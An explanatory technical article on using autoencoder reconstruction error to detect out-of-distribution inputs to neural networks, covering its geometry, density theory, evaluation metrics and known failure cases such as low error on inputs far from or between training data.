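# Autoencoder reconstruction error as a warning that a neural network is outside its training distribution

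## What problem is the method meant to solve?

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The difference between the input and the reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, is usually small for inputs that resemble the training data and large for other inputs. A large error can therefore warn people who rely on another network, the monitored network, that an input probably differs from the training data and that the monitored network's output may be wrong. The idea dates from 1992, when it was used to check a network that steered a vehicle. It is now one of many methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

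### Why good test results do not carry over

Take a classifier trained to sort clear photographs into cats and dogs. Its builders measure its error rate on photographs that they kept out of training. How much does that number reveal about later photographs? Statistics gives a precise answer as long as the later photographs come from the same distribution. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the standard bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

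e(h) − ê(h) ≤ √[ (1/2n) · (log |H| + log(2/δ)) ]

Here ê(h) is the error rate of the classifier h on n sample images, e(h) is its true error rate over all images from that distribution, and |H| is the number of classifiers considered. For a finished classifier and a fresh test set, |H| is 1. With 10,000 test photographs and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014, so if the classifier errs on 5% of them, its true error rate is very probably below 6.4%.

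The bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the mean of the distribution that produced the sample. The inequality does not apply to the mean of any other distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds once the source of the photographs changes. Kouw and Loog give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The scanner's calibration and settings differ from those of older machines, so software trained on the older images fails on the new ones.

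Some error bounds apply across distributions, but they need more information. One that Kouw and Loog discuss includes the error of the best single classifier for both distributions, which nobody can compute without correct labels from the new distribution. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive a more practical bound but still call the general task "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". The task is difficult because many labelling rules agree on every training photograph but disagree elsewhere, and the training data cannot show which rule is right there.

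### Corrupted photographs and unknown classes

An image can fall outside the cat-and-dog classifier's training distribution in two main ways. The first is covariate shift, where the image looks unlike the training images but the correct label stays the same. For example, somebody may photograph a dog in fog or with an unsteady hand. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Researchers often imitate it with a standard set of 15 artificial corruptions, which *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) groups into noise, blur, weather and digital distortions such as heavy JPEG compression. Anthony and colleagues also studied a natural case by training classifiers on photographs of skin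 lesions without ink marks and testing detectors on photographs with them.

Somebody may also submit a photograph of an airplane. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. This is semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that the training data did not contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the airplane example to explain why a classifier may label such an image with high confidence. Training rewards features that separate cats from dogs but not features that separate animals from aircraft, and an airplane may happen to have some of the features that mark a dog.

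The two shifts are not always easy to separate. A photograph of a dog whose breed is absent from the training set still has the correct label "dog", as under covariate shift, but it differs from the training photographs in content rather than quality. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) treats such unseen subtypes as a separate case.

### Confidence without accuracy

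A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer typically multiplies a vector of numbers by learned weights, adds an offset and applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector a layer produces is called its representation of the input, or its activations. The output layer turns the penultimate layer's representation into one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. If "dog" scores 4 and "cat" scores 1, the probability of "dog" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. The probability of the top answer is called the softmax confidence.

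These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "neither". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling both scores, to 8 and 2, doubles the difference and raises the confidence to 99.8%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers pushes a ReLU network's confidence toward 100%. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that is scaled up far enough ends up in a region that extends without limit, where the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs.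 The team therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then forced the values back into the valid range. The confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

Networks can also be overconfident on ordinary photographs. The same kind of network averaged 95% confidence on its own test set and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. So confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, at least on average. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already proposed low softmax confidence as a simple warning of both wrong answers and OOD inputs, and later methods still need to outperform it.

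A network's confidence may fall much less than its accuracy on inputs unlike its training data. Su and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, into 25 broad categories such as dog or fungus, then tested them on subtypes absent from training. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across four datasets, confidence fell by an average of 9.9 points on unseen subtypes, compared with 17.3 points on images corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

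Corrupted inputs can make some but not all networks overconfident. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Under the most severe corruptions, this error rose from 0.063 to 0.288 for a network trained on CIFAR-100 but fell from 0.058 to 0.028 for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Adjusting confidence after training does not remove the problem on CIFAR-100. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compared methods that do this, and the calibration error of every one rose steadily with the severity of the corruption. An engineer who does not know which shift will occur therefore cannot rely on confidence to reveal it, and so has a reason to look for a separate signal.

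### How an autoencoder supplies a warning

An autoencoder learns without labels to copy its input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes its three parts as an encoder, a latent code and a decoder. The encoder g turns an input x into the latent code g(x), a vector that is usually much shorter than x. The decoder f turns the latent code into a copy f(g(x)) of the same size as x. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the training loss, the average difference between input and copy over the training data, usually measured as squared distance.

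The short latent code is meant to stop the autoencoder from passing every input through unchanged. In Michelucci's example, the inputs are handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and a latent code of 16 numbers gives imperfect but mostly legible copies. A code of 64 numbers gives much better copies, while with 8 numbers a 4 comes back as a 9. Sixteen numbers cannot record 784 arbitrary pixel values, so the autoencoder has to rely on patterns that the training digits share. An input that lacks those patterns should come back distorted.

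To build the detector, an engineer trains an autoencoder on the monitored network's training data, or on one layer's representations of those data. The engineer then measures the reconstruction errors on familiar inputs held out from training and picks a threshold that few of those errors exceed. Each new input goes through both the autoencoder and the monitored network, and an error above the threshold raises a warning. The method requires no changes to the monitored network and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

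### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The method assumes that a high reconstruction error means the input is unfamiliar, and that the monitored network's output is unreliable when the input is unfamiliar. These claims are separate, so a detector could identify every unfamiliar input and still predict the network's mistakes poorly.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The authors use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring only for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and they place autoencoder reconstruction error in this category. They use out-of-model-scope monitoring, more commonly called error detection, for detecting inputs on which the model fails. Drawing on earlier work, they describe OOD detection as "at best, a rough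 proxy" for actual errors, because a network may answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs and wrongly on familiar ones.

A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar input. It must get the airplane wrong, since both available answers are wrong, but a light fog over the dog may leave its output unchanged. Even on the unseen subtypes that Su and colleagues used, ResNet-50 named the right category 60.7% of the time, so a perfect detector of new subtypes would have flagged about six correct answers for every four wrong ones. A classifier can also misclassify familiar photographs. Li and colleagues point to ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, so that more than one label is defensible. These photographs come from the training distribution, and a perfect OOD detector would flag none of them.

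An input's distance from the training data carries information about whether the network will fail on it, but in some tasks very little. Ziomek and colleagues measured this link with a different signal, the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a representation lies from the average training representation, in units of the data's own spread. They compared it with the network's prediction loss on each input. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.08 to 0.49 across the nine tasks.

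### How researchers score a detector

Papers on this topic often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an OOD input, gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen negative case, such as a familiar input. Suppose two airplane photographs have reconstruction errors of 9 and 4, and three ordinary pet photographs have errors of 2, 3 and 5. The airplane has the higher error in five of the six possible airplane-pet pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

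FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. For example, if the threshold accepts 95 of 100 familiar pet photographs and 20 of 50 OOD airplane photographs, the FPR95 is 40%. A "false positive" here is an OOD input that passes as familiar. Lower is better, and results vary widely with the test. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, report that a method that adjusts softmax confidence cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 above 60% for warnings based on the output scores, including softmax confidence.

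Researchers can also compute AUROC for error detection, with wrong answers as positives and right answers as negatives. A detector that scores well on OOD inputs may not score well on errors, so researchers comparing detectors have to state which they measured.

Neither number depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector always flags it. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, the detector also flags about 50 of the other 999, so only about one warning in 51 is correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a warning.

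### What a warning can trigger

The simplest response to a warning is to withhold the classifier's answer. Hein and colleagues suggest that a doctor can then check the case in medical diagnosis, and that other sensors can take over in a self-driving car. A vehicle can also slow down to give people or backup systems time to act. For cases where the system must output something, Ziomek and colleagues propose shifting the prediction further towards a cautious default as the input moves away from the training data. Someone has to choose that default in advance using their own judgement, because a warning score contains no information about the right answer.

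Flagged inputs can also be used later to retrain the network. The hospital with the new scanner could collect the images that set off warnings, have radiologists label them and retrain the software on them. Under covariate shift, this may be more useful than the warning alone, since the owner of a cat-and-dog classifier presumably wants it to work in fog. Li and colleagues similarly argue that under mild covariate shift, many users would prefer a network that still answers correctly to one that only flags the input as different.

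## What does reconstruction error measure?

In the simplest autoencoders, reconstruction error is the squared distance from an input to a flat surface fitted as closely as possible to the training data. In most practical autoencoders, the surface is curved and the error only approximates this distance. It can be misleading to treat the error as the distance to the nearest training example or as the probability of the input, though people often do.

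### Distance to a flat surface

The flat case comes from principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that summarises data with many coordinates by a few directions. PCA first subtracts the average training input, which centres the data on the origin. It then finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first d directions span a flat surface through the origin, which is a line if d is 1 and a plane if d is 2.

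To compress an input, PCA records its coordinates along these d directions. To decompress it, PCA combines the directions in those amounts, which gives the nearest point on the surface. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, write the two steps as

y = xV, x̂ = yVᵀ

where x is the input as a row of numbers, y is its code, x̂ is its copy, and the columns of V are the d directions, each of length 1. The residual x − x̂ is the part of the input that the d directions cannot express. It stands at a right angle to the surface, so its squared length is the squared distance from x to the surface.

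Suppose every training point has the form t(1, 1), with many values of t spaced evenly between −2 and 2. These points all lie on one diagonal line, so a single direction, (1, 1)/√2, is enough to reproduce them exactly. The test point (3, −1) has coordinate (3 − 1)/√2 = √2 along that direction, so its copy is (1, 1). The residual is (2, −2), and the squared error is 2² + (−2)² = 8. In general, a point (a, b) has a squared error of (a − b)²/2.

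Bouman and Heskes average the squared differences over the coordinates, which would give 4 here. Other papers take a square root. These choices do not change the ranking of inputs with the same number of coordinates, but a threshold chosen for one version is wrong for another.

Real training points also scatter around the surface. If the points in the example had a variance of 0.01 perpendicular to the line, their average squared error would be 0.01, because PCA discards only that variation. An engineer would then compare the error of 8 with 0.01 rather than with zero.

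### What a linear autoencoder learns

The encoder and decoder of a linear autoencoder only multiply by weights, with no ReLU or similar function. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that when such an autoencoder reaches its lowest possible training error, it reconstructs inputs exactly as PCA does with the same number of directions. Training cannot settle in a worse minimum, because at every other point where the training error is level, some change to the weights still lowers it. The error on a new input, whether familiar or unfamiliar, is therefore its distance to the PCA surface.

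The latent codes can differ from those of PCA. In the line example, one encoder could average the two coordinates, turning (3, −1) into the code 1, and its decoder could repeat that number to give (1, 1). Another encoder could add the coordinates to get 2, and its decoder could halve the code before repeating it. Both autoencoders produce the same copies and the same errors. With longer codes, an encoder can mix the entries in any way that the decoder can undo.

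In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau (1992) used this result to explain why the method worked on the steering network, but noted that the result did not strictly apply because the network was nonlinear.

### Curved surfaces

Photographs of a dog slowly turning its head form a curved path through the space of pixel values, and a nonlinear autoencoder can follow such a path. The decoder's outputs for all possible latent codes form a surface that may bend, which researchers call a manifold. If the code has d entries, the surface has at most d dimensions.

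Every copy lies on this surface, so the squared error is at least the squared distance from the input to the surface. It can be larger, because the encoder may map the input to a point other than the nearest one. Training pushes the encoder towards the nearest point for training inputs but does not measure its error on others. A large error can therefore mean that the input is far from the surface, that the encoder mapped it to a point much farther away than the nearest one, or both.

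In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks (2021) call the error a "rough distance measurement". They trained an autoencoder on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so no two images could be more than √784 = 28 apart. The average distance between an input and its reconstruction was about 2.4 for new digits and 7.9 for pictures of clothing. Clothing looks very different from digits, so this is an easy test, but it shows the larger error on unfamiliar inputs that the method relies on.

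### Near the surface but far from the data

A point farther from the training data can have a smaller reconstruction error, because the surface continues past the training points. In the line example, the line continues past the last training point, (2, 2). The test point (6, 4) has the copy (5, 5) and the residual (1, −1), so its squared error is 2, a quarter of the error of (3, −1). But (6, 4) is at a squared distance of 4² + 2² = 20 from its nearest training point, (2, 2), while (3, −1) is at a squared distance of only 8 from the training point (1, 1).

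The difference follows from Pythagoras' theorem. When a training point lies on a flat surface, its squared distance from a test point is the squared distance from the test point to the surface plus the squared distance from there along the surface to the training point. For (6, 4), this is 2 + 18 = 20. Reconstruction error includes only the 2, and a test point on the line would have zero error however far it was from the training points.

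Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, proposed using the latent code to measure what reconstruction error misses. Their score adds the reconstruction error to the Mahalanobis distance between an input's code and the average training code, after scaling both to comparable sizes. In the line example, with the average of the two coordinates as the code, the training codes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.15. The code of (6, 4) is 5, more than four standard deviations from the mean, and the code of (3, −1) is 1, less than one standard deviation away. The Mahalanobis distance therefore flags (6, 4), which has the smaller reconstruction error, and the reconstruction error flags (3, −1).

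The team trained autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time and treated the other nine as OOD. For each digit, they chose the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone. Even so, the combined score had a lower FPR95 (the share of other digits that passed as familiar) for eight of the ten digits. FPR95 fell from 50.6% to 26.3% for the digit 9 but rose from 27.2% to 65.6% for the digit 5, so adding the distance can also make detection worse.

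A low error is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar. In Bui and Marks's example of a watchdog for a classifier of kittens and puppies, an image of something else may happen to lie on the surface. A high error doesn't prove that an input is anomalous either, although Bui and Marks regard it as sufficient. An autoencoder may copy a rare but legitimate training image badly, and any threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags the other 5%.

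### What a denoising autoencoder reveals about density

A short latent code helps keep an autoencoder from returning every input unchanged. *Deep Learning of Representations* describes another safeguard, the denoising autoencoder.

 

A denoising autoencoder learns to recover each training input from a copy with random noise added. This training allows the latent code to be longer than the input.

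Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out how the copies of such an autoencoder relate to p(x), the probability density of the training data, which is high where training inputs are common. They assumed normally distributed noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Many clean inputs could have produced a given noisy input x. The copy with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those clean inputs, weighted by how probable each one is. More of them lie on the side where the data are denser, so the average shifts that way. When the noise is small, the shift is

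r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x)

where r(x) is the copy of x. The vector ∇ log p(x), called the score, points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise.

If ε is the noise, the exact shift is the average of p(x + ε)ε divided by the average of p(x + ε). For small noise, p(x + ε) is close to p(x) + ∇p(x)·ε. In the numerator, the p(x) term averages to zero because the noise is symmetrical, and the other term averages to σ²∇p(x). The denominator is close to p(x). The shift is therefore approximately σ²∇p(x)/p(x), which equals σ²∇ log p(x).

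For a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant, so its slope is −x and the copy is approximately x − σ²x. With σ = 0.1, the input 0 stays at 0, 1 becomes 0.99 and 3 becomes 2.97, with squared errors of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0009. The approximation is good here, since the exact best copy is x/(1 + σ²), or about 2.9703 for the input 3. The error grows as the density falls, so here it ranks inputs perfectly by density.

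That ranking depends on the density having a single peak. Suppose instead that half the data come from a normal distribution centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, both with standard deviation 1. At 0, midway between the peaks, their contributions to the slope of the log-density cancel, so the error is zero. At 4, just beyond one peak, the slope is about −1 and the squared error is about 0.0001, even though the density there is about 27 times the density at 0. The error reflects the slope of the log-density, which is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a peak.

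Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a two-dimensional spiral. The reconstruction error was close to zero on the spiral, but also halfway between its arms, where there were no data. This contradicts some earlier researchers' interpretation of reconstruction error as an energy, meaning a quantity that rises as the log-density falls.

The formula holds only for very small Gaussian noise, squared error and continuous inputs, as *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) summarises. It also assumes an autoencoder with unlimited capacity and data, and a density p(x) above zero. The last condition matters most for OOD detection. The theorem does not define a correct copy where the density is zero. Where the density is tiny, small noise almost never moves a training example there, so training hardly constrains the copy. In one of Alain and Bengio's experiments with very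 little noise, the copies moved correctly near the spiral but erratically farther away. More noise usually fixed this but made the estimate of the density blurrier.

Alain and Bengio proved a similar result for autoencoders trained with a penalty on how strongly the reconstruction responds to small changes in the input. They expected the pattern to extend to other regularised autoencoders but did not prove it for those constrained only by a short code.

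### Why the error is not a probability

Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (2022), in *ZigZag*, express a common view when they write that reconstruction error can estimate the likelihood that an input belongs to the training distribution. They cite Alain and Bengio, among others, but that theorem gives the slope of the log-density rather than its value. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, state that the error is not a likelihood and show what it would take to build a density from it:

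p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

Here ℓ(x) is the reconstruction error, T is a positive constant, and Ω is the integral of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the total probability equal 1. Because the total is fixed, a low error in one region, which gives that region a high probability, would leave less probability for other regions. Ordinary training doesn't account for this trade-off, because it lowers the error on training inputs and ignores the error everywhere else.

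In the line example, the error is zero along the whole infinite line, so Ω is infinite and the construction does not define a density. Limits on pixel values keep Ω finite for images, but computing it would require the error on every possible image. Yoon and colleagues instead approximate its effect during training by generating inputs that have low error and raising the error on them.

The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a paper on a competition using maps of matter in the universe, notes that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising a likelihood if the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a fixed variance. But this is the likelihood of an input given its copy, and it leaves out how probable the copy is. The point (6, 4) is close to its copy (5, 5), but (5, 5) is unlike any training point. The paper also treats unusually small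 errors as suspicious, which would make little sense if a smaller error always meant a more probable input.

The size of the error also depends on the units. If an engineer multiplies every pixel value by 10 and rescales the autoencoder to match, all squared errors grow a hundredfold, even though the inputs are just as familiar as before. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in software that learns by trial and error, warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability of abnormality. An engineer can convert the error into a percentile by comparing it with the errors on held-out familiar inputs. But an input whose error is larger than 99% of those is not necessarily 99% likely to be unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs may be rare.

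Reconstruction error is not the probability that the monitored network is wrong. When the autoencoder copies raw photographs, the error calculation uses neither the correct label nor the network's answer.

### Other ways to compare an input with its copy

For the steering network, Pomerleau measured reconstruction error as 1 − ρ instead of squared error, where ρ is the correlation between the pixels of the input and those of the copy. To get ρ, one multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, averages the products, subtracts the product of the two image means, and divides by both standard deviations. This measure is unaffected by differences in overall brightness and contrast, which Pomerleau wanted because these sometimes varied even on familiar roads.

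A third option is to divide the length of the residual by the length, or norm, of the input, as Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does because inputs with small norms tend to have small errors. The three measures can disagree even on images of four pixels:

| Input | Copy | Squared error | 1 − correlation | Residual length ÷ input norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
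| (2, 4, 6, 8) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (2, 4, 6, 8) | (4, 2, 8, 6) | 16 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first copy has the right pattern at half the brightness, and the second has the right brightness but swaps neighbouring pixels. The first copy has the larger squared error, but its correlation with the original is perfect. The third row is the first row at a tenth of the brightness, which makes its squared error a hundred times smaller but leaves the other two measures unchanged.

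The best measure depends on which differences affect the monitored network. If a new camera produces darker images and the network is sensitive to brightness, correlation may miss the change that causes mistakes. If the network tolerates such changes, squared error may raise needless alarms. Dividing by the norm keeps some sensitivity to brightness but becomes unstable for inputs close to zero.

Squared error also gives every direction of the residual the same weight, although an autoencoder may routinely make much larger errors in some directions than in others. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, therefore apply the Mahalanobis distance to the residual, dividing the squared error in each direction by the residual's usual variance in that direction on familiar inputs. If this variance is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a residual of 2 in the first direction has a squared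 error of 4 but a scaled score of 1, which is ordinary. A residual of 1 in the second direction has a smaller squared error, 1, but its scaled score is 100.

Di Salvo and colleagues tested this on a network's representations of medical images, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin lesions. Compared with an autoencoder's plain error, the scaled score raised the average AUROC from 81.6% to 86.0% and lowered the average FPR95 from 50.7% to 42.7%. The gain was largest on skin lesions, where AUROC rose from 50.9%, close to guessing, to 59.2%, which is still poor.

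## When does an autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well?

Ordinary training minimizes reconstruction error only on training inputs, so an autoencoder may reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. Known cases include inputs far beyond the training data, inputs between groups of training data, new combinations of familiar parts, and very simple images. Researchers have proposed several fixes since 2018, but *OOD-RL-Bench* still listed the problem as a limitation of expressive autoencoders in July 2026.

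### Far beyond the training data

In the line example, the point (100, 100) has zero error, although it is about 139 units from the nearest training point, (2, 2).

Bouman and Heskes proved that PCA always allows such points. Suppose an input a lies on the PCA surface. Then a = cVᵀ for some code c, where the columns of V are again the d directions. These directions have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The copy of a is therefore

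aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

and the error is zero. To find such an input far from the data, one can start from the copy of a training input at the edge of the data and move outward along the surface. The error stays at zero, and a long enough move takes the input farther than any chosen distance from every training input.

The proof also covers a linear autoencoder at its lowest training error, because it makes the same copies as PCA.

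Adding a ReLU may remove the failure in one direction but not in another. Suppose the encoder averages the two coordinates, adds 2 and applies a ReLU, and the decoder subtracts 2 and repeats the result. The training points have codes between 0 and 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the autoencoder reproduces them exactly. It also reproduces (100, 100) exactly, from the code 102. For (−100, −100), the ReLU replaces −98 with 0, so the output is (−2, −2) and the squared error is 19,208.

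Bouman and Heskes use a similar example and offer an intuition for why larger ReLU networks behave the same way. They suggest that only a few of the network's units have outputs above zero at the edge of the data, and that no more units switch on or off farther out, so the network acts there as a linear function plus a constant. This fits the result of Hein and colleagues that an input scaled up far enough ends up in a region that extends without limit.

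In such a region, the copy of x is Γx + B in Zhou's notation, where Γ is a matrix and B is a constant vector. If the input is tu, a direction u multiplied by a growing number t, the residual is t(u − Γu) − B. Its length grows in proportion to t unless Γu = u, so the error can stay low at any distance only along directions that Γ leaves unchanged. A latent code with d entries allows at most d independent directions of this kind.

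Trained networks come close enough to this condition to reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. In one area well outside the data, the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. They also tried the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. This limited the range of the outputs, so the autoencoder no longer reconstructed distant points well. However, deep networks of sigmoids are hard to train, and most image autoencoders use ReLUs in every layer except the last.

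### Images that pass any threshold

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same failure in images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number latent code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed each one. One code, outside the area occupied by the training digits, produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepts even one training image would also accept this shape.

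For an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1, the search found a blend of the two digits with a reconstruction error of 0.022. The lowest error on the training images was 1.61. In another area of low error, the search found a strongly slanted 1. A user would probably want the detector to accept that image, so low error on inputs unlike the training examples is not always a fault.

The latent code in this experiment had only two numbers, far too few to pass every input through unchanged. So the failure here can't be due to an overly long code, which some researchers had blamed for failures of this kind.

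The failure appeared in only some runs, depending on the digits chosen and on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. Areas of low error could also vanish or pass through the training data after one epoch and return after the next. An engineer who has only familiar inputs can't tell from the training error whether a particular autoencoder has such an area.

Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, found similar instability with images of random pixels. They trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with various code lengths and two random seeds. When the code was short, the autoencoders often turned random pixels into something that looked like a digit, but the digits changed with the seed. The inputs were too unlike digits to be copied accurately, but the experiment shows how little the training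 data determine about copies of distant inputs.

Bouman and Heskes searched only among images that the decoder could produce, where low errors are most likely. This showed that undetectable images exist, but not how often one would turn up by chance. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. It reached an AUROC of 86.6%, so a detector can do fairly well on average and still miss some inputs completely. Bouman and Heskes advise engineers to search for such inputs before relying on a detector. Someone who knows the detector can also search for them.

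### Adding distance in the latent code

Denouden and colleagues proposed a score that combines the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance of the latent code from the mean. They divided each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar inputs to put the two on the same scale. The score would flag (100, 100) because that input's latent code is about 87 standard deviations from the mean.

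Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error helped most when the code was longer than it needed to be. With the digit 0 as the familiar class, the share of other digits that passed as familiar (FPR95) fell only from 4.0% to 3.5% with a code of 8 numbers, but from 76.4% to 9.5% with 128. A longer code gives the surface more directions in which unfamiliar inputs can lie, and the distance catches some of those inputs. But with 798 numbers, more than there are pixels in the image, the combined score had an FPR95 of 72.6%, worse than the 50.0% for the error alone.

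Agarwala and colleagues provide some independent support for using the latent code. They analysed how strongly an autoencoder responds to small changes in its input or latent code. Even when the reconstruction of random pixels looked like a digit, its latent code could be quite different from those of real digits.

Bouman and Heskes doubt that latent distance is reliable, because an unfamiliar input may also have a code close to familiar ones. Zhou addresses this problem by compressing the latent space until familiar codes fill most of it. When the familiar data form several groups, the average code may lie in the empty space between the groups, a case that the single-digit tests of Denouden and colleagues don't cover.

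### Between groups of training data

In the earlier example with two groups of data centred on −3 and 3, Alain and Bengio's formula gives zero error at the midpoint, 0, although the density there is about 1/45 of that at either centre.

The Mahalanobis distance does not help in this example. If the code is the input itself, the mean code is 0 and the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. The midpoint is then at distance 0 and the centre of each group is at distance 0.95, so the combined score would rank the midpoint as the most familiar input. Measuring the distance to the nearer group's mean would fix this, because the midpoint is three within-group standard deviations from both centres. However, the engineer would first have to identify the groups.

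In this example, a denoising autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well only in a narrow range around the midpoint. The slope of the log-density is −x + 3 tanh(3x), and its magnitude rises steeply on either side of the midpoint. With noise of σ = 0.1, the squared error at 0.5 is about 0.0005, five times the error of about 0.0001 one standard deviation beyond a centre. Near the midpoint, only inputs within about 0.13 of it have an error below 0.0001.

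An autoencoder with a short code can also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well when they lie between groups of training inputs. The decoder is continuous, meaning that small changes in the code produce small changes in the reconstruction. If one group of inputs has codes near 0 and another has codes near 1, the codes in between must decode to a path that joins the groups. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on two separate clusters in the plane. It reconstructed points halfway between the clusters with less error than it did some of the training points.

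### Familiar parts in new combinations

An autoencoder may also learn to copy strokes and curves separately, without learning which combinations form a digit. Yoon and colleagues trained one on all ten handwritten digits, then tested whether its reconstruction error could distinguish intact digits from altered ones. The AUROC was 52.3%, close to guessing, for digits with the top or bottom half erased, and 76.1% for images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another.

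Whole unfamiliar digits can cause the same problem. The team left out one digit at a time and trained the autoencoder on the other nine. When the missing digit was 1, the AUROC was 13.1%, meaning the autoencoder usually reconstructed a 1 better than the digits it had trained on. A 1 is a single stroke, and other digits contain similar strokes. The digit 9 was also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 53.7%, perhaps because a 4 laid over a 7 makes a similar shape.

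A shorter code can reduce this failure, but making the code too short lowers the AUROC again. In a separate test with the digit 9 left out, the AUROC was 62.6% with a code of 2 numbers, 82.5% with 8 and 52.5% with 32. Finding the best length this way requires examples of the missing digit, which an engineer would not have. In the main test, the team instead chose the length using plain grey images as the unfamiliar inputs, and the AUROC for 9 was 53.7%.

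### Simple images

Zhou gives the example of an image in which every pixel is zero. If the autoencoder's layers add no offsets, each layer multiplies zeros by its weights and passes zeros to the next. The autoencoder then reconstructs the image perfectly, even if no training image resembled it.

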